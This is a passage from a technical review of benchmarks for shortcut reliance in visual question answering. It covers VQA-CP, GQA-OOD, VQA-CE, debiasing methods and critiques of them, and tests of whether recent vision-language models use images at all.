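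Sanchez and colleagues caution that their one-point estimate comes from small datasets, with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and they expect less variation on larger ones. But scores on Camelyon17 vary by seven points between seeds, even though it has 85,054 test patches. Those patches all come from ten slides at a hospital that was not in the training data, so their number is a poor guide to how much scores will vary.

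## What do shifted question-answering benchmarks measure, and what have methods gained on them?

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, and picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. It can often do well without using the photograph. In one widely used dataset, "tennis" is the most common answer to questions that begin "what sport", so a model that always answers "tennis" to these questions will often be right. Researchers use the term "language prior" to mean that certain answers tend to follow certain wordings, whatever the photograph shows.

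The VQA v2 dataset was designed to weaken these priors by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. The priors remain, and a network given only the question still scores 43% on the validation set, where the same answers are common as in training. Ordinary validation therefore can't show how much a model relies on the image.

### Changing which answers are common

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a test in which priors learned in training no longer predict the answers. They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" fall in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white. A greedy procedure then assigned each group to either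 training or test, and ensured that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training.

The resulting benchmark is VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". Version 2 has about 438,000 training questions on 121,000 images and 220,000 test questions on 98,000 images. Answers that are common for a given question opening in training are usually rare for that opening in the test set. For "what sport", the most frequent answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing". The photographs in both sets come from the same source, so the shift is only in how questions and answers go together.

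The table shows how early models did when trained and tested on each version of the data.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 32.1% | 8.8% | 19.4% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% | 38.9% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% | 38.4% |
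| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.7% | 36.3% | 41.0% |

The last model had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, and it lost 23 points. (The first row would be zero if the several people who answered each question had always agreed.)

On yes/no questions, every model did worse than a coin toss. When questions with a given opening go to training if the answer is "yes" and to the test if it is "no", the opening predicts nearly every training answer. This correlation is nearly as complete as the one in the cow example, and a model that learns it will be wrong on most of the matching test questions. A model could also score well on those questions without using the image, by giving whichever answer was unusual for that opening in training.

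### Rare answers and counterexamples

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, kept the training data unchanged and scored frequent and rare answers separately. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses GQA, a dataset of real photographs with 1.7 million automatically generated questions. GQA's annotations sort the questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of a rose. Whether an answer is rare therefore depends on the object as well as the wording, so blue is rare for a rose but common for a violet.

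They kept only groups with lopsided answers, which they measured by normalised entropy:

ē = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

Here pᵢ is the share of questions in the group with answer i, and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common, and they kept only groups below 0.9. Within each group, an answer is rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. Suppose the answers to 100 rose questions are red (70), pink (20), white (6) and blue (4). The normalised entropy is 0.63, so the group is kept. The average is 25 questions per answer, so the limit is 30, which makes red frequent and the other three colours rare.

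On the test questions, a network given only the question scored 34.8% on frequent answers and 24.0% on rare ones. UpDn, a standard VQA network that uses objects detected in the image, scored 49.1% and 42.1%. These gaps are much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, partly because the limit of 1.2 includes answers that aren't very rare. With stricter limits, accuracy on rare answers fell to about 30 points below overall accuracy.

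Some of this weakness on rare answers probably comes from errors in visual recognition. When Kervadec and colleagues gave a model the true list of objects in each picture, its accuracy barely depended on how rare the answer was. If a model can't distinguish a red rose from a blue one, guessing red gives the best accuracy on ordinary data because red roses are more common.

Both benchmarks concern priors that come from the question. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that combine words with objects in the image. They described every VQA v2 training example by the words in its question, the objects a detector found in its image, and its answer. A data-mining algorithm then searched for frequent combinations and turned them into rules. One rule gives the answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains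 a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matches.

The search found about 1.12 million rules that matched at least about eight training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. About 90% of them combined words and objects. A classifier that used only these rules scored 42.3% on the validation set, nearly as high as a neural network given only the question (44.1%).

The benchmark, VQA-CE, consists of the 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. In one example, the picture contains a racket and the question is which sport's field is in the background. The correct answer is soccer, but UpDn and a larger pretrained network both answered "tennis". UpDn scored 63.5% on the whole validation set and 33.9% on VQA-CE.

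That 30-point drop overstates the effect of shortcuts, because the counterexamples contain fewer yes/no questions and are probably harder in other ways too. Comparing models on the same counterexamples is more informative. BLOCK, which combines question and image in a more elaborate way, beat UpDn by 0.4 points overall but scored a point lower on the counterexamples. There is also direct evidence for some rules. On 31 validation questions with the words "what", "this" and "sport" and a skateboard in the picture, UpDn always answered "skateboarding" and was wrong four times.

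| | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Re-split VQA v2 | Ordinary GQA | Ordinary VQA v2 |
| Shortcut that fails | Opening words | Usual answer for the kind of question and object | Combinations of words and objects |
| Test questions | About 220,000 | 1,063 with rare answers, 1,733 with frequent ones | 63,298 |
| Separate validation set with a similar shift | No | Yes | No |

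### How debiasing methods work

Most methods for reducing language priors begin with a model that sees only the question, and use it to identify training examples whose answers the prior already predicts. The simplest method reweights these examples. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used it as a baseline, giving each example the weight 1 − b, where b is the question-only model's probability for the correct answer. If that model assigns a probability of 0.8 to yellow and 0.2 to green when the question asks for a banana's colour, an example with a yellow banana gets a weight of 0.2 and one with a green banana gets 0.8. Like JTT, this method needs the training data to contain some exceptions to the prior that it can upweight.

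Their own methods train the main model as part of an ensemble, then use it alone after training. In the basic version, the ensemble's probability for each answer is proportional to p × b, where p is the main model's probability and b is the other model's. For a yellow banana, the main model can give both colours 0.5 and the ensemble will still give yellow 0.8. For a green banana, the main model has to give green about 0.94 for the ensemble to give it 0.8. Most of the training incentive to use the image therefore comes from exceptions such as the green banana.

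The product is justified only if the bias and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known. When they aren't, the main model can learn to cancel out the other model's errors. In a synthetic test with three classes, it gave the class favoured by the bias a probability of 22.5% in cases where the bias was uninformative and 33% would have been neutral. The Learned-Mixin method deals with this by learning how far to trust the bias on each example:

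p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

where g(x) is never negative. The model can defeat the purpose by setting g(x) to zero and absorbing the bias itself, so a further version, Learned-Mixin+H (LMH), adds an entropy penalty that keeps the bias term active.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) attaches a question-only branch to the main model during training. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the method multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss. In the paper's example, this raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.8 to 0.94, which cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more from the green banana and less from the yellow one.

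Other methods alter the training examples. CSS, which Long Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, hides important objects in the image or words in the question. In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) made 679,000 new examples from the VQA-CP training set. They erased objects and filled the gaps with an image-generating network, inverted the colours of objects, and negated questions or replaced words in them. For example, they changed "Is the lady holding the baby?", which has the answer "yes", to "Is the lady not holding the baby?", which has the answer "no".

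In *Check It Again*, Si, Lin and colleagues (2021) use two models in sequence. The first shortlists up to 20 answers. The second combines each answer with the question to form a statement, then checks the image again to score how well it supports that statement.

The table gives VQA-CP v2 scores reported by Si et al. and Gokhale et al. The last column is for a copy of the model trained on VQA v2. LXMERT is a pretrained network, so its rows are best compared with each other.

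| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn (2018) | 39.7% | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| RUBi (2019) | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| LMH (2019) | 52.5% | 69.8% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 61.6% |
| CSS (2020) | 59.0% | 84.4% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| MUTANT with UpDn (2020) | 61.7% | 88.9% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 62.6% |
| LXMERT (2019) | 46.2% | 42.8% | 18.9% | 55.5% | 74.2% |
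| Shortlisting with LXMERT and LMH (2021) | 66.7% | 86.0% | 62.3% | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| MUTANT with LXMERT (2020) | 69.5% | 93.2% | 67.2% | 57.8% | 70.2% |

Overall scores rose by more than 20 points in about two years, but most of the gain was on yes/no and number questions. CSS scored 42 points higher than UpDn on yes/no questions and two points higher on "other" questions, such as those about colours, sports and objects. RUBi gained 26 points over its own baseline network on yes/no questions and nothing on "other" questions.

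### Gaming the benchmark

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argued that VQA-CP had become an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The paper pointed to three common practices.

Many methods relied, by design or by accident, on how Agrawal's team built VQA-CP. The usual training answers are rare in the test set, so a method can gain just by pushing a model away from them. VQA-CP also has no validation set, and most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Clark and colleagues said they had done this for LMH and called it an important caveat. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers usually retrained it on VQA v2. Opposite answers are about equally common there, so a method that reverses the priors does little visible damage.

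To show how much these practices could inflate scores, Teney, Kafle and colleagues tested deliberately crude methods. One ignores the image and picks an answer at random, in proportion to how often each answer follows the question's opening words in training. Another inverts those frequencies. If 90% of the training answers after some opening are "yes" and 10% are "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. If the test frequencies are exactly reversed, it will be right on about 82% of those questions.

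A third always outputs the second-ranked answer of a trained UpDn network. The fourth, the random-image penalty, is closer to published methods. It repeats each training question with an image from another question, and penalises the network for giving the original answer a high probability.

The next table compares these methods on the VQA-CP test set, on 8,000 held-out questions from the VQA-CP training distribution, and on VQA v2 after retraining.

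| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Test, all | Held-out training questions | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| Inverted random guesses | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| UpDn | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 31.8% |
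| UpDn, random-image penalty, weight 5 | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, weight 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

Inverted random guessing beat every earlier method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Forbidding the top answer nearly doubled UpDn's yes/no score. It also raised UpDn's overall score slightly, but halved its accuracy on held-out training questions.

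The usual check on ordinary data failed for the random-image penalty. With a weight of 12, the penalty gave a higher overall test score than any published result in the comparison, the best of which was 52.0%. But the same network lost more than ten points on the held-out questions. A copy retrained on VQA v2 lost less than three, which looks small next to the gain of almost 17 points on the test.

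The "other" questions are much harder to game, because random guessing almost never gets them right. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommended judging methods on these alone, and some improvement remains. With training and testing limited to "other" questions, the random-image penalty raised accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered it by about two points on held-out data. An earlier method called unshuffling, from some of the same researchers, improved on its baseline from 43.3% to 48.1% and lost less than one point on held-out data. It treats different parts of the training data as separate environments, but its best results came from dividing the data by how the questions open, which is how Agrawal's team built the shift.

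The critique applies less to methods that alter training examples. Gokhale and colleagues say that MUTANT uses no knowledge of the test answers, and reversed priors can't easily explain its gain of almost five points over UpDn on "other" questions. Its much larger gain on yes/no questions could come from more balanced training answers. If most training questions that begin a certain way have the answer "yes", negating them or erasing the objects they mention produces mostly "no" answers. This evens out the frequencies, which should help on VQA-CP even if the model gets no better at recognising what is in the images. MUTANT also needs outlines and names for the objects in its training images, so Si and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

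### Do the gains appear on other tests?

If debiasing had taught models to use the image, it should also have helped with rare answers and counterexamples. The table combines results from Kervadec et al. and Dancette et al., who each applied several debiasing methods to UpDn and trained it on ordinary data. The GQA-OOD score for LMH comes from a version without the entropy penalty; that version did better on this benchmark. LfF ("learning from failure") is a general method that wasn't developed for VQA-CP.

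| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CE, counterexamples | VQA v2, whole validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.7% | 42.1% | 33.9% | 63.5% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 35.7% | 32.3% | 61.9% |
| LMH | 52.1% | 32.2% | 34.3% | 61.2% |
| LMH with CSS | 59.0% | – | 34.4% | 53.6% |
| Random-image penalty | 55.4% | – | 34.4% | 63.3% |
| LfF | 39.5% | – | 34.3% | 63.6% |

No method beat UpDn by more than half a point on the counterexamples, a difference that a change of random seed might explain. The largest gain came from the random-image penalty, which its inventors had presented as a baseline with no practical value. LMH with CSS scored 19 points higher than UpDn on VQA-CP but ten points lower on the ordinary validation set.

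The methods reduced accuracy on GQA-OOD. LMH lowered it by ten points on rare answers and 13 points on frequent ones. The gap between the two narrowed, so the network apparently relied less on frequent answers, but it didn't get better at finding the right ones. Some of the loss may come from applying the methods to a dataset they weren't designed for.

An earlier study had also raised doubts about what VQA-CP scores measure. Two methods that did well on VQA-CP train a network to attend to the image regions that people consider relevant to the question. According to Kervadec and colleagues, Robik Shrestha and colleagues found in 2020 that training the network to attend to random regions worked at least as well.

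The newer benchmarks GQA-OOD and VQA-CE fixed some of the problems. Both let researchers test the same trained model on ordinary and unusual questions, and GQA-OOD also has a shifted validation set for tuning. Reporting practices changed more slowly, and in 2021 Si's team still reported overall accuracy on VQA-CP alongside separate VQA v2 results. Attention has since moved to other benchmarks. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) write in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that tests such as VQA-CP were designed to detect shortcuts, whereas the developers of newer tests also worry that the test material is already in the models' training data.

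### Diverse models on yes/no questions

The question-only methods work only if someone has identified the question as the source of the shortcut. The gradient penalties of Teney and colleagues don't require this. In 2022 they tried the penalties on the yes/no questions in GQA, applying them to the gradients with respect to the 2,048 image features. They used a simplified version of UpDn that averages the question's word vectors into one vector and the features of the detected objects into another. This averaging discards word order and most information about the objects' positions, so the network cannot reliably distinguish a man to the left of a hammer from a man to the right of it.

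They measured accuracy on the ordinary GQA validation set and on the frequent and rare answers in GQA-OOD's validation set. In a group where the only answers are "yes" and "no", the entropy threshold means the more common answer makes up at least 68% of the group. The last column shows how similar the models' heat maps were.

| Training | Models | Ordinary validation | Frequent answers | Rare answers | Heat-map correlation |
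|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 67.9% | 70.4% | 66.5% | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | 16 | 68.6% | 71.2% | 67.3% | – |
| Independence penalty | 3 | 67.6% | 70.5% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Independence penalty | 16 | 68.1% | 71.1% | 69.6% | – |
| Independence and manifold penalties | 3 | 68.7% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 0.59 |
| Independence and manifold penalties | 4 | 69.2% | 72.9% | 70.5% | – |
| Independence and manifold penalties | 8 | 68.8% | 71.5% | 69.1% | – |
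| Independence and manifold penalties | 12 | 69.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% | – |
| Independence and manifold penalties | 16 | 69.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% | – |

With three models and both penalties, accuracy on rare answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5%, while ordinary validation accuracy rose by less than one point. These figures use oracle selection, applied separately to each set. The ordinary models were also chosen by oracle selection, and the best of 16 reached only 67.3% on rare answers, so the gain doesn't come from having more models to choose from.

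But the model that did best on rare answers may not be the one that did best on frequent answers. When a question has only two possible answers, a model can improve on the rare ones by choosing the usual answer less often, much as inverted guessing did on VQA-CP. To rule this out, we would need to know how the model that scored 72.5% did on frequent answers, but the published results give only the best score for each set.

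The gain also varies with the number of models, in no clear pattern. Accuracy on rare answers falls from 72.5% with three models to 69.1% with eight, then rises to 71.5% with 16. An oracle should do better with more models to choose from, so the dip suggests either that results vary by a few points between runs or that the penalties reduce accuracy when there are more models to keep apart. The average over the five settings is 70.6%, so a gain of about four points over three ordinary models is a safer estimate than six.

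Teney and colleagues tested whether the models relied on different parts of the image by computing Grad-CAM scores for the detected objects and comparing the resulting rankings between pairs of models. The average rank correlation fell from 0.68 for ordinary models to 0.59 with both penalties, so the rankings differed more but were still largely similar. The independence penalty alone lowered the correlation further, to 0.57, with almost no gain on rare answers, so relying on different regions isn't enough to make a model more accurate. In one example, three models used different parts of the picture to answer whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, and all three wrongly answered "yes".

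The improvement on rare answers disappeared when the experiment was repeated on all of GQA's questions, with three models and the same settings. Ordinary training reached 35.6% accuracy on rare answers, and the penalised versions reached 33.8% to 35.2%. On frequent answers, the penalties raised accuracy from 53.3% to as much as 55.8%. Heat maps from the ordinary models already had a correlation of only 0.14 on this task, and just one of the four penalised versions lowered it further.

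## Do current vision-language models still answer without looking?

Most of the debiasing methods in the previous section trained a fairly small network on a single question-answering dataset. Vision-language models are first pretrained on large collections of images and text. A model trained on images of roses in many colours may be less likely to guess that a rose is red.

### Pretraining and changing priors

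Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this hope in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*. They tested two pretrained networks, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on VQA-CP, where answers common in training are rare in the test set. One version of ALBEF picks an answer from a fixed list, and the other writes its answer word by word.

| ALBEF version | Image–text pairs in pretraining | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Drop |
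|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from a list | None | 64.0% | 40.1% | 23.9 |
| Picks from a list | 14 million | 70.3% | 45.2% | 25.1 |
| Writes its answer | None | 61.4% | 36.6% | 24.8 |
| Writes its answer | 14 million | 72.1% | 49.6% | 22.5 |

Every version of both networks lost between 21.8 and 25.6 points. Pretraining reduced the drop for the version of ALBEF that generates its answers and slightly increased it for the other version. But the size of the drop is a poor guide to pretraining's effect here, because pretraining raised both versions' accuracy on both datasets. It added 13 points to the generative version's VQA-CP score, so it helped with shifted questions, but most of the drop remained.

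CF-VQA, a method designed to counter language priors, dropped only 9.9 points without any image–text pretraining. It scored 53.6% on VQA-CP, four points above the best ALBEF, and 63.5% on VQA v2, almost nine points below it. (The paper's table seems to print these two scores the wrong way round.)

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the networks on one question-answering dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy always fell, by at least 5.3 points. One cause was the form of the questions. VQA v2 mostly asks about chairs with "What is … sitting on?", whereas GQA asks "What kind of furniture is …?". A ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 was right about chairs 48% of the time on VQA v2 and 38% on GQA. Another cause was strict scoring, which rejects "table" when the expected answer is "on table". When people judged the answers instead, scores rose by as much as 33.5 points, which narrowed the gap between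 datasets but did not close it.

### What counts as out of distribution now?

ViLBERT and ALBEF learned from a few million image–text pairs, while newer models learn from far more, often from undisclosed sources. According to Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, researchers have therefore moved from relying on hidden test sets to looking for overlapping text, which they use to estimate how much of a test a model has already seen. Some newer tests avoid the problem by using events that happened after the model's training data ends.

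If a company doesn't disclose what a model was trained on, outsiders can't say for certain which images are out of distribution for it. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute criterion that doesn't depend on the training data. It counts an object as out of distribution if the object has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form.

Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, are used to find such objects by scoring how well a picture matches a label. A model flags an object if the score for its true label is below 0.05 or if another label scores higher. Objects that one model flags go into a "simple" set, and objects that both flag go into a "hard" set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes/no questions about everyday photographs and street scenes. Each object gets two questions with opposite answers, one asking whether the picture contains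 it and one asking whether it is absent, so a model can't gain by always saying "yes".

| Model | Ordinary items | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024) | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell 27 points from the ordinary items to the hard set, where guessing would score 50%. Lin and colleagues write that accuracy falls steadily from ordinary to simple to hard for every model, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on the hard set than on the simple one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised InternVL2-8B (2024) from 59.1% to 69.3% on the hard set, but lowered GPT-4o from 92.0% to 78.1% on the ordinary items.

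The reason accuracy falls is less clear. A cow at the edge of a beach scene might get a low score because cows rarely appear on beaches, which would be a shortcut failing, or because it is tiny or half hidden. OODBench selects objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 fail to match, so it collects both kinds. For open models, the paper compares a sister dataset with their training data and finds little overlap. For closed models such as GPT-4o, its evidence that the items are out of distribution is the drop in accuracy itself, which small or hidden objects would also cause. OODBench shows that these models miss many objects in the picture, but it can't show how often a shortcut is the cause.

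### Taking the image away

The question-only networks in the previous section needed their own training, but researchers can now run a more direct test by asking the same model a question with and without its image. Without the image, the model often still answers confidently. *Mirage Probes* (2026) credits Asadi and colleagues with the term "mirage" for this behaviour.

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about videos from three benchmarks without seeing the videos. The table gives the models' accuracy.

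| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The wording of some questions reveals the answer. One asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the correct answer is that it becomes more colourful. Others need only general knowledge, such as what a person holds on to while descending a cliff (a rope). To exclude such questions, VideoMME discarded those that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Later models know more and eliminate options better, so a filter like this goes out of date.

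Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough for 40–60% of the questions, but that figure includes lucky guesses. If a model can work out a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.2% on VideoMME implies that it could work out about 44% of the questions, and GPT-5's 48.2% implies about 31%.

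Guessing matters even more when a test counts the questions that at least one of several models gets right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both 2026), with the images removed. At least one model was right on 46.1% of the questions. Guessing alone can produce a high rate on this measure. If five models guess independently and at random on a yes/no question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

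| Type of question | At least one model right without the image | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Other open-ended | 17.5% | No chance level |

The open-ended questions are the most informative because a model can't get them right by picking an option at random. On the other two types, the models did worse than independent guessing, partly because they sometimes gave no answer. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them, so its results are weak evidence of what it could have guessed.

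*HumanVQA* (November 2026) tests Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) along with many older models. Across all the models, accuracy on the 960 items ranged from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it, so the best models must have got a good deal of information from the images.

### Changing the question instead

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images, with their original questions, from 21 public datasets of charts, documents, everyday scenes and puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions for each image. It based three on the original question or simpler sub-questions. It wrote the fourth from the image alone, with instructions to make it hard and give no hints about what the image shows. Another language model judged the answers.

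The table compares the original questions with those written from the image alone. Only six of the eleven models were tested without images, because of the cost of running the others.

| Model | Original question | Question from image alone | Original, no image | From image alone, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 74.3% | 35.9% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 64.6% | 31.6% | – | – |
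| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 61.1% | 33.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 64.8% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 69.3% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 50.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024) | 39.8% | 15.2% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (2025) | 49.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

Accuracy probably fell on the new questions because they are harder. Singla and colleagues present the fall as a sign that models rely on the wording of familiar questions, but in their own test without images, Qwen3.5-9B answered only 8.7% of the original questions correctly, so text alone can't explain much of its 69.3% accuracy with images. Claude rated the difficulty of the new questions at 4.07 out of 5, against 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for the new questions.

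The paper also reports that open models fell furthest, to 10–16%, while proprietary models held at 27–38%. But Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, scored highest on these questions.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on images that contradict what usually goes together, and replaces those images with visual noise as a control. Models could still answer some questions correctly when shown only noise, by relying on which things normally occur together.

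### Shortcuts inside the newer tests

A model that receives no picture, or a picture without the necessary detail, should decline to answer. Several benchmarks test this by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) checked whether something other than the missing evidence reveals which questions are unanswerable. They fed each question and its options, without the image, into a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), then trained a small network on the resulting features to predict whether the question was answerable.

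On one benchmark, MM-UPD, this text-only classifier averaged 90.2% accuracy and reached 99.8% on one category of questions. Some of this may not be a flaw, because a question can be unanswerable for reasons visible in the text, such as options that make no sense. But a high score on such questions does not show that a model has examined the picture.

An image alone can also reveal the answer. Another benchmark, TUBench, creates unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells. A classifier that saw only the images recognised these questions with 99.7% accuracy, because it only had to detect a blank cell.

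He and Chen built a replacement, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. They started with 30,386 generated questions and used a text-only classifier to discard those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable, which left 8,357. Another model then checked the unanswerable ones against the pictures. The final benchmark has 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable. On these, the text-only classifier scored 48.2%, no better than chance. However, the filter and this test used features from the same Qwen model, so a low score is unsurprising. A different network might still find cues in the wording.

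They tested models on 300 of these questions in two ways. In one, the model received only the question and the photograph. In the other, it had to say whether the photograph was enough to answer the question.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions when simply asked | Recognised unanswerable questions when told to judge | Recognised answerable questions when told to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
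| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

The four models are recent, but three are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. When simply asked the questions, they answered most of those that the photograph couldn't settle. When told to judge whether a question was answerable, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4 mini could usually tell. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most questions unanswerable, including those the photograph could settle, so its 98.7% is little evidence that it can tell the difference.

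The features inside smaller Qwen models also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, even when the models answered the unanswerable ones. As with the tumour networks on Camelyon17, the features held useful information that the output didn't reflect.

Other new benchmarks contain simpler shortcuts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B (2026) scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume, apparently because the options followed a fixed layout. On some other tasks in the benchmark, removing the images lowered accuracy by up to 60 points, so an average over all tasks would have hidden the problem.

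### Medical questions without the scan

Medical questions often contain enough clinical detail to suggest a diagnosis without the image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions with medical images. The models averaged 29.7% with only the answer options, 54.0% with only the text, and 62.6% with everything available, so adding the images raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

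Wang and colleagues also selected 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%, far below the 20–25% expected from random guessing with four or five options. This suggests that the selection favoured questions on which the text points to a wrong answer. The set is useful for catching models that ignore the image, but it is not an unbiased sample of medical questions. They caution that their results don't mean models never use images.

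Another way to test a model is to give it the wrong image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. On PathVQA, which asks about pathology images, a model trained only on text scored 56% with the right images and 65% with shuffled ones. With only 100 questions, the difference has a standard error of about seven points if we treat the two scores as independent, so it may be chance, but the right images gave no sign of helping. For a model trained with images, shuffling changed only about a third of its answers. This is weaker evidence that the model ignores the images if many of the questions are yes/no, because two different images will often have the same correct answer.

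Some medical benchmarks seem to require the image. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without the image fell close to chance. Without a scan, MedGemma-4B (2025), a medical model, nearly always chose "no pathology seen", while GPT-5 spread its guesses over the options. MedGemma was therefore right on almost all the healthy patients and wrong on almost all the sick ones. A hospital that saw only its average score could mistake this default answer for some ability to recognise healthy scans.

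### Training models to look

The recent remedies mostly change the training data or the reward. Zhang and colleagues removed every training question that GPT-5 mini could answer from the text alone, which left 69.1% of the original 263,071. Clark and colleagues' 2019 reweighting baseline followed the same logic. With 16 frames per video, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions raised its average on the three video benchmarks from 54.6% to 56.8%, and its average on the questions that require the video from 42.9% to 45.2%. In the best case, training on the filtered data beat training on all of it by 6.2 points.

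Singla and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, giving most of the reward for the right answer and the rest for the right format. On 100 held-out questions written from the image alone, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. On 200 questions from sources absent from training, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the type of question used in training. The second result is better evidence, since the first may partly reflect learning the format. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the model relies less on the text, because the reward is the same whether it reads an answer from the picture or guesses it from the question.

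He and Chen trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before responding. On VAD-R, a small Qwen model's accuracy at choosing between answering and declining rose from 56.7% to 86.3%.

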